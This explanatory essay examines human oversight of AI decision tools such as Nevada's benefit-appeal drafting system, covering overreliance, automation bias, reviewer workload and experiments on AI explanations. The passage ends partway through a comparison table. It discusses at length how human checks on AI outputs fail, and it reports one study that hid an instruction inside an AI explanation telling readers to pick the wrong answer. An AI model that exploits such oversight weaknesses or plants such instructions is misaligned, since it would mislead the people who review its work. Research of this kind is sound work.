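# The time, staffing and training workers need to understand AI outputs before acting on them

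## What it means to understand an AI output before acting on it

Government agencies, hospitals, banks and employers increasingly let an AI system recommend or draft a decision and ask an employee to approve it before it takes effect. This is usually called human oversight, which means that people monitor an AI system, judge its outputs and can intervene. Many systems also display a reason with each output, in the hope that it will help employees judge when to accept the output. One claim is that explanations produce well-placed trust only when staff have the time and training to process them. If so, much of the cost of oversight comes from staff time and training rather than software.

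### A draft ruling and a queue

Nevada's unemployment agency has bought a Google-run tool that drafts rulings on benefit appeals. A person who appeals gets a hearing before a referee, a state employee who then has 30 days to issue a written decision. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the software processes the hearing record and documents, looks up the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must sign off on. The draft recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim and includes the system's analysis, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

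The referee is a reviewer, meaning the employee who must decide whether to act on an AI output, whatever their job title. The analysis is an explanation, meaning anything on the screen that purports to show why the system produced the output, such as a written reason, a chart or highlighted factors. Checking the output means comparing it with the evidence in the case, here by opening the documents and looking up the statute, rather than just reading the analysis and agreeing with it.

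Understanding an AI output before acting on it takes time, which the tool is meant to save. An agency official told The Nevada Independent that a written decision took three hours on average and that the AI needs five minutes. A spokesperson later said that review can add 10 to 30 minutes. Suppose a referee has six hours a day for rulings. The referee could complete two by hand, twelve with half-hour reviews, or thirty-six with ten-minute reviews. Those six hours are the referee's review capacity, meaning the hours available in a period for checking at the required depth. Workload is the number and difficulty of the cases and other tasks the reviewer must handle in that period. If a manager sets a target of thirty-six rulings a day, every referee who would have taken half an hour per review is under time pressure, meaning a limit or target that leaves less time for a case than the reviewer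 would otherwise take.

Nevada's pandemic backlog of appeals has since subsided, but other agencies still have long queues. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns* reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs had 600,000 disability claims pending when it defended its AI tools before a congressional subcommittee. The department's acting deputy chief information officer said that a trained employee decides every claim. Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that staff cuts had affected 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and that the department punishes employees who miss production standards.

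### Knowing the system, knowing the reason, spotting the error

People use the word "understand" for three different things. A referee may understand how the tool works in general, including what material it draws on and how often it errs. Researchers call this kind of information a global explanation. A referee may also understand why the tool recommended denying a particular claim, and researchers call the reason for a single output a local explanation. Or the referee may be able to tell whether that recommendation is wrong. The claimant needs the referee to have this third ability, and neither kind of explanation guarantees it.

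In Nevada's own tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong state law and sometimes failed to gather information from all the appeal documents. (The agency's director says that both problems are fixed.) A referee could know the software thoroughly, follow every step of its analysis, and still think the ruling was sound when a document had been missed, because nothing in an analysis of four documents shows that there was a fifth. The referee would have to open the file to find the omission, which mostly takes time. The wrong statute is easier to catch because the referee can look up the citation, but recognizing that the law doesn't fit mostly takes training.

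*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) builds on this distinction to argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In its standard example, an AI highlights what it claims is a path to the exit of a maze, and anyone can trace the line to see whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, when a system predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and lists the factors that weighed most, the list describes the computation but doesn't help the reader tell whether the prediction is right. In the paper's survey of experiments, explanations allowed verification in five of 29 tasks, and those five were the only clear cases in which a person and an AI together did better than either alone. However, Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves, after the results had been published.

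The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that explanations tend to clarify how a system handles routine cases but may not expose its limits in unusual ones, where the reviewer matters most.

### Trust and reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour, because the two can differ in practice. A person can trust a system without ever having tested it, or have to rely on one they distrust, as a referee with thirty-five more drafts waiting may well have to. A survey asking staff whether they trust the tool would not show that they rely on it despite distrusting it.

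Employers should want appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Trust is well placed when it leads to that behaviour. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Researchers usually measure overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. A common source of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence.

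The table gives results for the four possibilities from an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and specifications. The percentages are shares of all decisions.

| | AI right (75%) | AI wrong (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer follows | Appropriate reliance: 54.2% | Overreliance: 15.3% |
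| Reviewer rejects | Underreliance: 20.8% | Appropriate reliance: 9.7% |

These people rejected 30.5% of the advice, and two thirds of what they rejected was correct. They caught 9.7 of every 25 wrong outputs, a detection rate (the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers catch) of 39%, and rejected 28% of the right ones. Even if every justified rejection had led to the correct answer, they would have been right 64% of the time, against 75% for someone who accepted everything. They were amateurs pricing cars, and trained referees might do much better. There is little research on this so far, as 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

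### Why agreement rates mislead

Organisations rarely know which outputs were wrong, but they can easily count how often staff agree with the AI. The remainder is the override rate, the share of all AI outputs, right or wrong, that reviewers change or reject. Nevada's contract required a 90% success rate. In a hypothetical example based on that rate, three referees review 100 drafts, 90 of which are right.

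| Referee | Agreement rate | Wrong drafts caught | Right drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 100% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
| Rejects every tenth draft unread | 90% | about 1 of 10 | about 9 of 90 |
| Checks every draft, without error | 90% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 |

A manager could not tell a careless rejecter from a perfect checker by their agreement rates alone. The better the AI, the smaller the gap in agreement rate between a reviewer who accepts every draft without looking and one who catches every error. If 98 of 100 drafts are right, the first agrees with the AI 100% of the time and the second 98%.

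Override rates also change when the software changes, even if the staff work the same way. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a tool that matches the health conditions on benefit applications to a central list. Its first version found the correct match only 35% of the time, leaving agents to correct the other 65%, according to The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits*. The department now reports 87%. If agents were equally careful with both versions and caught every error, their override rate would have dropped from 65% to 13%. The published figures don't show whether they did catch every error. The Nevada standard is also circular, because a draft counts as a success when state workers judge it correct, so measured accuracy rises if the workers are inclined to agree.

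A reviewer also needs more than an opinion of their own. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic system that is right 90% of the time and doctors who are right 80% of the time. If there are two possible diagnoses and the errors are unrelated, the doctor and the system will disagree in 26 of 100 cases, and the system will be right in 18 of those. A doctor who always sticks to their first opinion will be right 80% of the time, and one who always defers to the system will be right 90% of the time. To do better, the doctor has to identify the 8 disagreements in which the system is wrong, which requires further evidence about the patient.

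The 8 and the 18 are also the cases to count, because in the rest the reviewer and the AI would have agreed anyway. To identify them, the reviewer has to record an answer before seeing the AI's. This is one form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes the reviewer think first. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses these first answers to measure how often people who were right keep their answer despite wrong advice, and how often people who were wrong switch to right advice.

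Researchers have not agreed on one measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts that some report the two kinds of mistake separately, some combine them, and some only test whether a person with AI does better than the person alone. Joint accuracy can make an explanation seem more helpful than it is. In the used-car experiment, explanations improved accuracy by making people agree more with an AI that was right three times in four, without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

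### Four conditions for effective oversight

The most widely used account of what a reviewer needs is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers. It says that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person is effective at oversight if and only if four conditions are met, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

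Causal power means that the person can change what happens. An observer lacks it, and so does someone whose corrections nobody acts on. Sterz and colleagues think time pressure removes this power only in extreme cases, such as when an override button works for only a split second. In an office, time pressure probably becomes a problem well before that point. If rejecting a draft means writing the ruling by hand, the referee needs three hours and has perhaps thirty minutes. Sterz and colleagues would likely call rejection an unattractive but real option, but when enough cases are waiting, it differs little from having no option.

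Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see what to do and when. Explanations are part of this, as are the time needed to open the file and the training needed to make sense of it.

Self-control means that the person can decide on a course and follow through, which requires attention. People lose self-control when they are exhausted or when a task is so dull that their minds wander. Staffing affects self-control because heavy caseloads tire people. The EDPS calls this condition agency and puts somewhat more emphasis on the freedom to override an output without fear of consequences from one's employer.

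Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. Production targets can weaken that motivation. The EDPS recounts that in Australia's Robodebt scheme, targets favoured the volume of debt notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

Sterz and colleagues judge that training can support all four conditions, that time pressure undermines causal power and epistemic access, and that exhaustion undermines every condition except causal power. These are reasoned judgements, not measurements. Later work repeats them. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) reports that an expert seminar adopted the four conditions and named workload, training, time and resources among the things to design for. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists available time as an organisational factor. Markus Langer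 co-wrote all three papers, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

On this account, an employer who explains an output to workers helps meet only one of the four conditions. Polish job centres ran a profiling system from 2014 to 2019 in which advisers could formally override a job seeker's classification, but the EDPS describes excessive workloads, insufficient training and some managers who forbade overrides. Showing advisers written reasons for each classification would not have fixed these problems. Sterz and colleagues also equate the first three conditions with moral responsibility, so on their view a reviewer who had no time to find out that a ruling was wrong is not fully responsible for signing it.

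### The claim in two forms

The strong form of the claim is that explanations improve appropriate reliance only when reviewers have enough time and training. The weak form is that explanations improve it more under those conditions. Both forms are about the gain from the explanation, which is how well people do with it minus how well they do without it, given the same time and training. They are easily confused with the much less controversial idea that unhurried, trained people do better in general.

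In two hypothetical cases, reviewers reject right outputs at the same rate regardless of time or explanation. In the first, hurried reviewers catch 30% of wrong outputs with or without an explanation, while an explanation raises the share that unhurried reviewers catch from 50% to 65%. These results are consistent with both forms of the claim, as far as time is concerned. In the second, an explanation raises the share from 30% to 40% for hurried reviewers and from 50% to 60% for unhurried ones. Time and explanations both help here, but both forms of the claim are false because explanations help hurried reviewers, and help them as much as unhurried ones. An experiment that varies only the explanation, or only the time, cannot distinguish these cases.

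The strong form is false if hurried or untrained people reliably catch more errors with an explanation than without one, and do not reject more good outputs as a result. The maze comes close to being a counterexample, since tracing a line takes seconds and no training. Defenders could restrict the claim to tasks in which the explanation does not itself prove the answer, which would still cover most of a benefits referee's work. The weak form is false if explanations help hurried people as much as unhurried people. They might even help hurried people more, by making checking quicker.

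Another possible result is that trained and unhurried reviewers get nothing from explanations either. The weak form would then be false. The strong form would technically still hold, because "only when" means that time and training are necessary, not that they are enough. But an employer would have no reason to pay for the explanations and would do better to spend the money on reviewer hours.

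## Why people skip checks: theories of effort and attention

Extra reviewer hours are only worth paying for if reviewers use them to check. People often don't check, even when the evidence is easy to open and they have been clearly told to look at it. Psychologists have several explanations, with different remedies. If checking takes too much effort, an employer can make it easier or shorten the queue, but a shorter queue may do little if reviewers' attention drifts because the system is usually right.

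### The price of a check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose whether to check an AI's advice. They can engage with the task, by solving it alone or verifying the advice, or they can go along with the AI. Going along takes almost no effort, unlike engaging, but it makes the person wrong whenever the AI is. In this account, people weigh the two options, largely without being aware of it, and choose the one that seems more worthwhile.

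Vasconcelos and colleagues put the idea in words. One simple way to turn it into a formula is to say that a reviewer checks when

p × d × B > t × w

Here p is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that a check catches the error, B is the loss that catching it avoids, t is the number of minutes the check takes, and w is what a minute is worth to the reviewer. The left side, pdB, is the expected gain from checking, and the right side, tw, is the value of the time it takes. The value of w depends on what the reviewer gives up by spending the minute on this case, such as keeping up with a target or leaving on time. It doesn't include their wage, which is the same whether they check or not.

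In an invented example, the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a check catches 70% of the errors, and catching one avoids a loss of 300 euros. The expected gain from a check is 0.05 × 0.7 × 300 = 10.50 euros. A check takes six minutes. On a quiet day, a minute is worth 1 euro to the reviewer, so the check costs 6 euros and the reviewer does it. When the queue fills up, a minute is worth 2 euros, so the check costs 12 euros and the reviewer skips it. If an explanation points to the right page of the file and cuts the check to four minutes, the cost falls to 8 euros and the reviewer checks again.

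| Value of a minute | Six-minute check, no explanation | Four-minute check, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 euro | Costs 6 euros: reviewer checks | Costs 4 euros: reviewer checks |
| 2 euros | Costs 12 euros: reviewer skips | Costs 8 euros: reviewer checks |
| 3 euros | Costs 18 euros: reviewer skips | Costs 12 euros: reviewer skips |

The explanation changes whether the reviewer checks only when a minute is worth between 1.75 and about 2.63 euros. Below that range it saves two minutes, but the reviewer catches 70% of the errors with or without it. Above that range the reviewer doesn't check even with the explanation. This fits poorly with the weak form of the claim, under which explanations should help more when reviewers have more time. If an explanation works only by making checks quicker, moderately busy reviewers gain the most from it. An explanation that also raised d would help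 unhurried reviewers catch more errors in checks they were going to do anyway.

A more accurate AI discourages checking, just as a longer queue does. If the error rate falls from 5% to 2%, the expected gain from checking falls to 4.20 euros, and a six-minute check is no longer worth doing even on a quiet day.

The 300 euros is the error's cost to the reviewer, which may be far less than its cost to the person affected. A claimant who wrongly loses 3,000 euros in benefits would value the same check at 105 euros. If reviewers rarely face consequences for the mistakes they sign off on, B for the reviewer might be 30 euros, and the check is then worth 1.05 euros, or about one minute of the reviewer's time on a quiet day. Some reviewers will care about the claimant's loss as if it were their own, but an employer can't count on all of them to do so. If Budzinski is right that the Department of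 Veterans Affairs punishes examiners who miss production standards, the department is raising w without raising B, and a reviewer who skips checks under those conditions is responding sensibly to them.

### Explanations that add reading without exposing errors

Suppose the employer also requires anyone who checks a case to read the AI's two-page analysis, which takes two minutes and doesn't help reveal mistakes. The check now takes eight minutes and d is still 0.7. On a quiet day the reviewer still checks, at a cost of 8 euros, but wastes two minutes. When a minute is worth 1.50 euros, the old check would have cost 9 euros and been worthwhile, but the new one costs 12 euros and the reviewer skips it. A persuasive analysis can also do harm. If it convinces the reviewer that the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, even a 6-euro check no longer seems worthwhile.

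Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, gave 23 healthcare professionals explanations with a similar limitation from CORONET, a tool that recommends whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. Each participant judged five invented patients with only the recommendation and a severity score, then five more with two charts added. One chart compared the patient with earlier patients, and the other showed which factors had raised or lowered the score. In each set, the researchers deliberately included one patient whom CORONET would wrongly recommend discharging. Both of these patients needed a hospital bed for reasons connected with their chemotherapy, but CORONET considers only the severity of COVID-19, so the chart of factors could not show what the tool had missed.

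The charts did not significantly change participants' trust, satisfaction or understanding of how the tool reached its recommendation. They added effort for some participants and did little to show the tool's limits. However, Wysocki and colleagues also report less automation bias, and some help with ambiguous cases and for less experienced staff. The study had 23 participants, one planted error in each condition and the same case order for everyone, so neither the harms nor the benefits are well established.

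### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 online workers, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. In some conditions the screen also highlighted the AI's path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones, as the effort account predicts. Highlighting the path made no detectable difference on easy or medium mazes but reduced overreliance on hard ones, where finding the exit without help takes the most effort. In the second experiment, the path appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. The list contained the same information as the highlighting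 but took much more work to follow, and people who got it did no better than people who got no explanation.

In the third experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors nearly impossible to miss. Overreliance fell to zero in this group, although it had only 15 people. In the fourth, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. Finally, 76 people chose between different amounts of pay for working with or without an explanation. Out of a possible 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions.

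These experiments are good evidence that effort and rewards affect whether people check, but weaker evidence about what happens in offices. A wrong answer in the mazes always came with an explanation that showed a visible collision, whereas the reasons that accompany a benefits ruling don't expose errors so reliably. The workers had no expertise to draw on, and no one suffered if they got a maze wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues also never varied how much time people had, so the formula's link between a fuller queue and skipped checks is still an extrapolation, which only experiments with time limits can test.

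The account is also difficult to refute, because researchers can always revise their estimate of how much effort a check takes after seeing the results. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that highlighting would help on medium mazes. When it didn't, they suggested that medium mazes may not have been hard enough. Similarly, they suggest that other researchers found no benefit because the task was too easy or the explanation too hard to follow. These explanations may be correct, but to test the account properly, researchers would have to measure the effort before they see whether people do the check.

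Vasconcelos and colleagues mention one earlier study of professionals, in which clinicians had no time to engage with explanations of individual predictions and asked for proof that someone had clinically validated the tool. In terms of the formula, they wanted to know p rather than get help with t, so that they could decide in advance how often to check.

### Effort is more than minutes

The formula counts the minutes a check takes, but a tiring minute is a greater burden than an easy one. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, measured time and effort separately. They asked 836 people to do simple tasks, such as summarising a text or naming Olympic medalists, either alone or with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Another 401 people only predicted how long the tasks would take. Their predictions for working alone were accurate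 on average, but people using the AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. Overall, those using the AI were no faster than people working alone, though they saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. They still rated the work as less effortful, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, and time and effort were only weakly correlated.

A reviewer might therefore skip a short check that requires hard concentration and do a longer one that only involves scrolling. Time savings may also be smaller than they feel. On a logic problem in the same study, people with the AI took nearly two minutes longer than people without it, and spent much of the extra time reading a wordy answer. An employer who sets a caseload by asking staff how much time the AI saves could well set it too high. But Yu and colleagues studied people producing answers, and reviewing someone else's draft may be different.

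It also seems unlikely that anyone repeats the calculation for every case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead develop general rules about whether and when to follow the AI. A referee might end up opening the file for denials but signing approvals without reading them. The formula could still describe how such rules form, but a rule can outlast the conditions that produced it. Staff who stopped opening files when they were busy may not start again when their workload falls.

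Some people who skip checks ignore the output instead of accepting it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice. People who considered themselves experts accepted less of the advice as the series went on, even though all of it was sound. The researchers attribute this to the burden of repeatedly reconciling the advice with one's own opinion. When the AI sometimes gave no advice, self-rated experts accepted more of the advice they got, whereas people who thought they knew little tended to accept less. So the same fatigue that makes a novice approve everything may make a confident senior employee ignore the system, which is underreliance. The role of burden is less certain than the change in acceptance, because the researchers assigned the AI's abstentions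 at random but could only measure the burden.

### When attention goes elsewhere

On the effort account, a reviewer who skips a check has in some sense decided to, but the attention account doesn't require a decision. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of people working with automated systems and concluded that complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that one assumes is working, occurs when other tasks compete for attention. People have little reason to keep watching a system that is usually right, while a ringing phone or an unfinished letter demands attention at once. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it and that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias.

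Automation bias produces omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured both in 120 medical students, who prescribed drugs for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. The researchers told the students that the system's alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with the built-in drug reference, which they could access directly from each alert.

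When the system failed to flag a dangerous prescription, the students missed it in 78% of scenarios, compared with 49% when there were no alerts at all. When it flagged a safe drug, they left the drug out in 64%, compared with 7% without alerts. They had the evidence, the instruction and enough education to use the reference, but most of them still followed the alert.

Lyell and colleagues had expected that complexity and interruptions might make students miss more errors, but neither had a significant effect. That result doesn't fit either account very well. On the attention account, an interruption should distract students from checking. On the effort account, students should miss more errors with eight drugs to look up than with three. But the study was designed to detect fairly large differences, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. The students also had little to gain from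 checking, since the patients weren't real and they received two movie vouchers however well they prescribed.

Lyell and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong recommendation. Researchers call this looking but not seeing. An employer who logged which files reviewers opened would be able to identify those who never look at the evidence, but not those who open every document and take in nothing that contradicts the draft.

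Reducing competing tasks may not be enough to make people check carefully. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when mental workload falls, so people with too little to do also perform badly. On this theory, a referee who signs accurate drafts all day at a leisurely pace may be less alert than one who has some demanding work in between. The theory is about operators monitoring machines, though, and a referee reading legal files may never be idle enough for it to apply.

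### The first answer seen, and lost practice

Anchoring is the tendency for a judgement to stay close to the first answer a person sees. Suppose a draft ruling states that a worker resigned, and the file contains an ambiguous email to her manager. A referee who reads the email first might wonder whether she was pushed out, while one who has already read the draft is more likely to see a resignation letter. The referee who starts with the draft still checks the file, so paying referees more for checks or reducing their other work wouldn't address the problem. Having them read the file before the draft might, which is an argument for cognitive forcing.

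An explanation could make anchoring worse by giving the reader more reasons to keep the first answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that this isn't inevitable, and their results support them, since nobody in the blue path group stuck with a wrong answer. But a line through a wall is an unambiguous error, and anchoring should matter most where the evidence is ambiguous. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes another approach, leaving out part of the explanation. This reduced overreliance in two experiments, one on shortest-path puzzles and one on correcting spelling and grammar. That is a little surprising if people only care about effort, because a reader has to work out the missing part. It makes more sense if the gap gets people to look at the problem themselves.

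Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied operators of automated industrial plants, described a slower process in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Operators who only supervise gradually lose the ability to do the work because they no longer practice it, yet automation leaves them with the unusual situations, which need the most skill. A referee who wrote their own rulings for ten years can probably tell when a draft applies the wrong statute. After several years of signing drafts, the same referee may be less sure, and a new colleague who has never written a ruling may not notice the error.

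In the invented example, lost practice lowers d. If d falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the expected gain from a check falls to 6 euros, which is what the check costs on a quiet day. If d falls any further, the reviewer has no reason to check. Skipping checks reduces practice even more, so skill could keep declining even if the queue and the software stay the same.

### Why more time alone might change nothing

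The accounts can all be true at once, since the same reviewer may skip a check one day and look at an output without noticing an error the next. But they lead to different expectations about what an employer can do, and the table shows roughly what each implies.

| Account | More time per case | Higher stakes for the reviewer | Explanations | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Helps if minutes become less precious | Help | Help if they make checks easier or more revealing | Helps if it makes checks quicker or better |
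| Attention | Helps little unless competing tasks go away | Help little, since lapses are not deliberate | Help if they draw the eye to the error | Simple practice and instructions are not enough |
| Anchoring | Helps little if the AI's answer still comes first | Uncertain | May strengthen the first answer | Helps less than changing the order |
| Lost practice | Helps if staff use it to work some cases unaided | Help little once the skill has gone | Help little if the reader can't judge them | Helps if it includes regular unaided work |

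Even on the effort account, which is the most favourable to extra time, a longer allowance per case doesn't necessarily lower w, the value a reviewer puts on a minute. If a manager raises the allowance from ten minutes to twenty, the reviewer can use the extra ten to clear another case, answer emails or go home early, and w stays as high as before. When w does fall, the reviewer's stake, B, may still be too small to justify a check. If B is 30 euros, a six-minute check is worth doing only if the reviewer values a minute at less than 18 cents.

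More time also doesn't give reviewers knowledge they lack, which makes experiments on time harder to interpret. If reviewers given more time catch no more errors, time may not matter for that task, or they may need the time but also need the skill to use it and a reason to care about the result. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to vary training or incentives along with time.

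## Experiments on explanations: whether people read them and whether they help

An explanation can only help a reviewer who reads it. Experimenters usually assume that participants do read the explanations, and compare the decisions of people who were shown them with those of people who weren't. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned such a comparison but found that many participants had barely looked at the explanations. They made that finding the subject of their paper, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*

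### A few seconds per explanation

The participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, using a table of grades, credits, family background and debts. For each of 15 students, they gave their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. One group saw only the suggestion, and three others also saw which facts had counted most towards it, as coloured highlighting in the table, a bar chart or written text. All three formats carried the same information. The analysis covers 283 people, none of whom worked in student support.

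In an experiment by Spillner and colleagues, half of the final decisions took less than six seconds. People took about 1.9 times as long with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text. The researchers attribute much of this difference to the formats, since a paragraph takes longer to read than a coloured cell. When the AI's suggestion matched the participant's own answer, the final decision took about half as long as when it didn't.

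In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations. It told readers to choose the wrong option, against both the data and the AI. Of the people who got this explanation, 87% missed the instruction, although they had all passed an ordinary attention check.

Spillner and colleagues concluded that they had designed the test badly and hidden the instruction too well. They had also put it in the easiest case of the set, where every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed, so participants had little reason to read on. The 87% figure is therefore much better evidence of how people treat reasons for something they already believe than of how they treat reasons for something they doubt.

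The healthcare professionals in the CORONET study behaved similarly. Wysocki and colleagues found that, with the charts, participants took a median of 38 seconds over decisions that followed the tool and 84 seconds over decisions that went against it. Without the charts, the medians were 48 and 61 seconds. The condition with charts always came second, so practice may explain some of the faster agreement.

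Skipping the explanation for an output one agrees with saves time and is usually harmless, except when the reviewer and the AI are both wrong. Spillner's participants were right 65.5% of the time on their own. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, both would have been wrong in about 9 of every 100 cases, and people spent little time on the explanation in such cases. Participants changed their minds after the AI had agreed with them in only 0.68% of cases. An employer who had reviewers record their own answers and then recheck only the disagreements would miss the same errors.

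### Why slower decisions were not more accurate

Participants were right less often when they took longer. They got 75.1% of final decisions right when they took under two seconds, 73.3% at two to five seconds, 72.7% at five to twenty seconds and 66.8% at more than twenty seconds. A manager could conclude from these figures that extra time is wasted.

But the participants chose how long to take, and they probably took longer over harder cases. Disagreement with the AI could produce the pattern by itself. If the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated, the two will be right about 84% of the time when they agree, but someone who always sides with the AI will be right only 59% of the time when they disagree. People spent about twice as long on disagreements, so slow decisions would tend to be less accurate even if the extra time helped. For example, if thinking for longer raised accuracy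 on disagreements from 50% to 58%, slow decisions would still be much less accurate than quick ones. To measure the effect of time, researchers have to assign it at random.

Spillner and colleagues also set no time limit, but their participants mostly didn't use the time they had. Most experiments on explanations likewise give people the chance to read carefully without ensuring that they do, so a null result doesn't show that explanations are useless to someone who studies them.

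### Following good advice and bad advice

When the AI disagreed with them, Spillner's participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they were somewhat able to tell the difference. Written explanations did little to help people with no prior experience of AI do this. They switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. People with AI experience did better with written explanations, switching in 51.1% of cases when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. With bar charts, though, they followed the AI more often when it was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%). Spillner and colleagues had no advance hypothesis about this breakdown and present it only as description, so the ranking of formats may not hold up.

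According to Mishra and colleagues, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people accept more of an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further.

The CORONET results seem to point the other way. Of the 23 healthcare professionals, 15 (65%) followed the tool's planted error when they saw only its recommendation, and 11 (48%) did when they also had the charts. The charts may have reduced overreliance, but each condition had only one planted error, and the one shown with the charts may have been easier to spot.

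Recent experiments have mostly replaced charts with written reasons, which are closer to what a tool like Nevada's displays. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively, for example by crediting effort instead of talent. The AI verdicts came from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and were right in 16 of every 20 cases. Each participant judged 20 cases without AI, 20 with the verdict alone, 20 with written reasons, 20 with highlighted words, and 20 with both reasons and highlights.

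Tutors accepted 66.0% of the wrong verdicts when they saw the verdict alone and 75.0% when they also saw written reasons. Among lay people, the rate rose from 75.5% to 79.7%. Written reasons also reduced underreliance, from 20.6% to 15.6% among tutors, so the gains and losses partly offset each other and overall accuracy did not change significantly. Highlighting had no detectable effect on either kind of mistake.

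These overreliance figures overstate the AI's influence. Without AI, the tutors made the same mistakes in 51.6% of those cases, so the AI's verdict added about 14 percentage points and its written reasons another 9. The percentages are also rough because each person saw only four wrong verdicts per condition.

The explanations also slowed tutors down. Tutors spent an average of 5.9 seconds on a case with the verdict alone, 10.3 seconds with written reasons and 11.1 seconds with highlighting. At those speeds, a tutor could get through about 610 cases an hour without reasons and about 350 with them, but the reasons did not reliably improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues suspect that the experiment encouraged people to be careful, and they wonder whether a teacher working late at night would read the reasons.

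Mishra and colleagues tested a different kind of display in their used-car experiment. They had the AI assess each car from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined assessment, while others saw all three. One might expect those who saw all three to examine a car more closely when the photograph-only and specification-only assessments disagreed.

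Participants responded instead to whether the two partial assessments agreed. When the assessments matched, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the detection rate from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both situations, so participants were reassured by a match that did not make the advice more likely to be right. A match might be a better sign in a working system, but here both assessments came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice.

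Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations for fact-checking in *Show me the evidence*. They gave 208 online participants eight claims each, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. An AI had judged each claim true or false and was wrong about half of them. One group read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and a third saw only the verdict with a certainty percentage. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used 39.5% of wrong verdicts when given reasons for the verdict, 32.1% when given reasons for the certainty and 35.5% when given neither. The differences were not statistically significant.

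The table compares these three experiments. The last column is the share of right advice that people followed minus the share of wrong advice they followed. This difference grows if an explanation helps people tell right advice from wrong, but stays about the same if the explanation only persuades them, because both shares rise.

| Experiment | Explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap (points) |
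|---|---|---|---|---|
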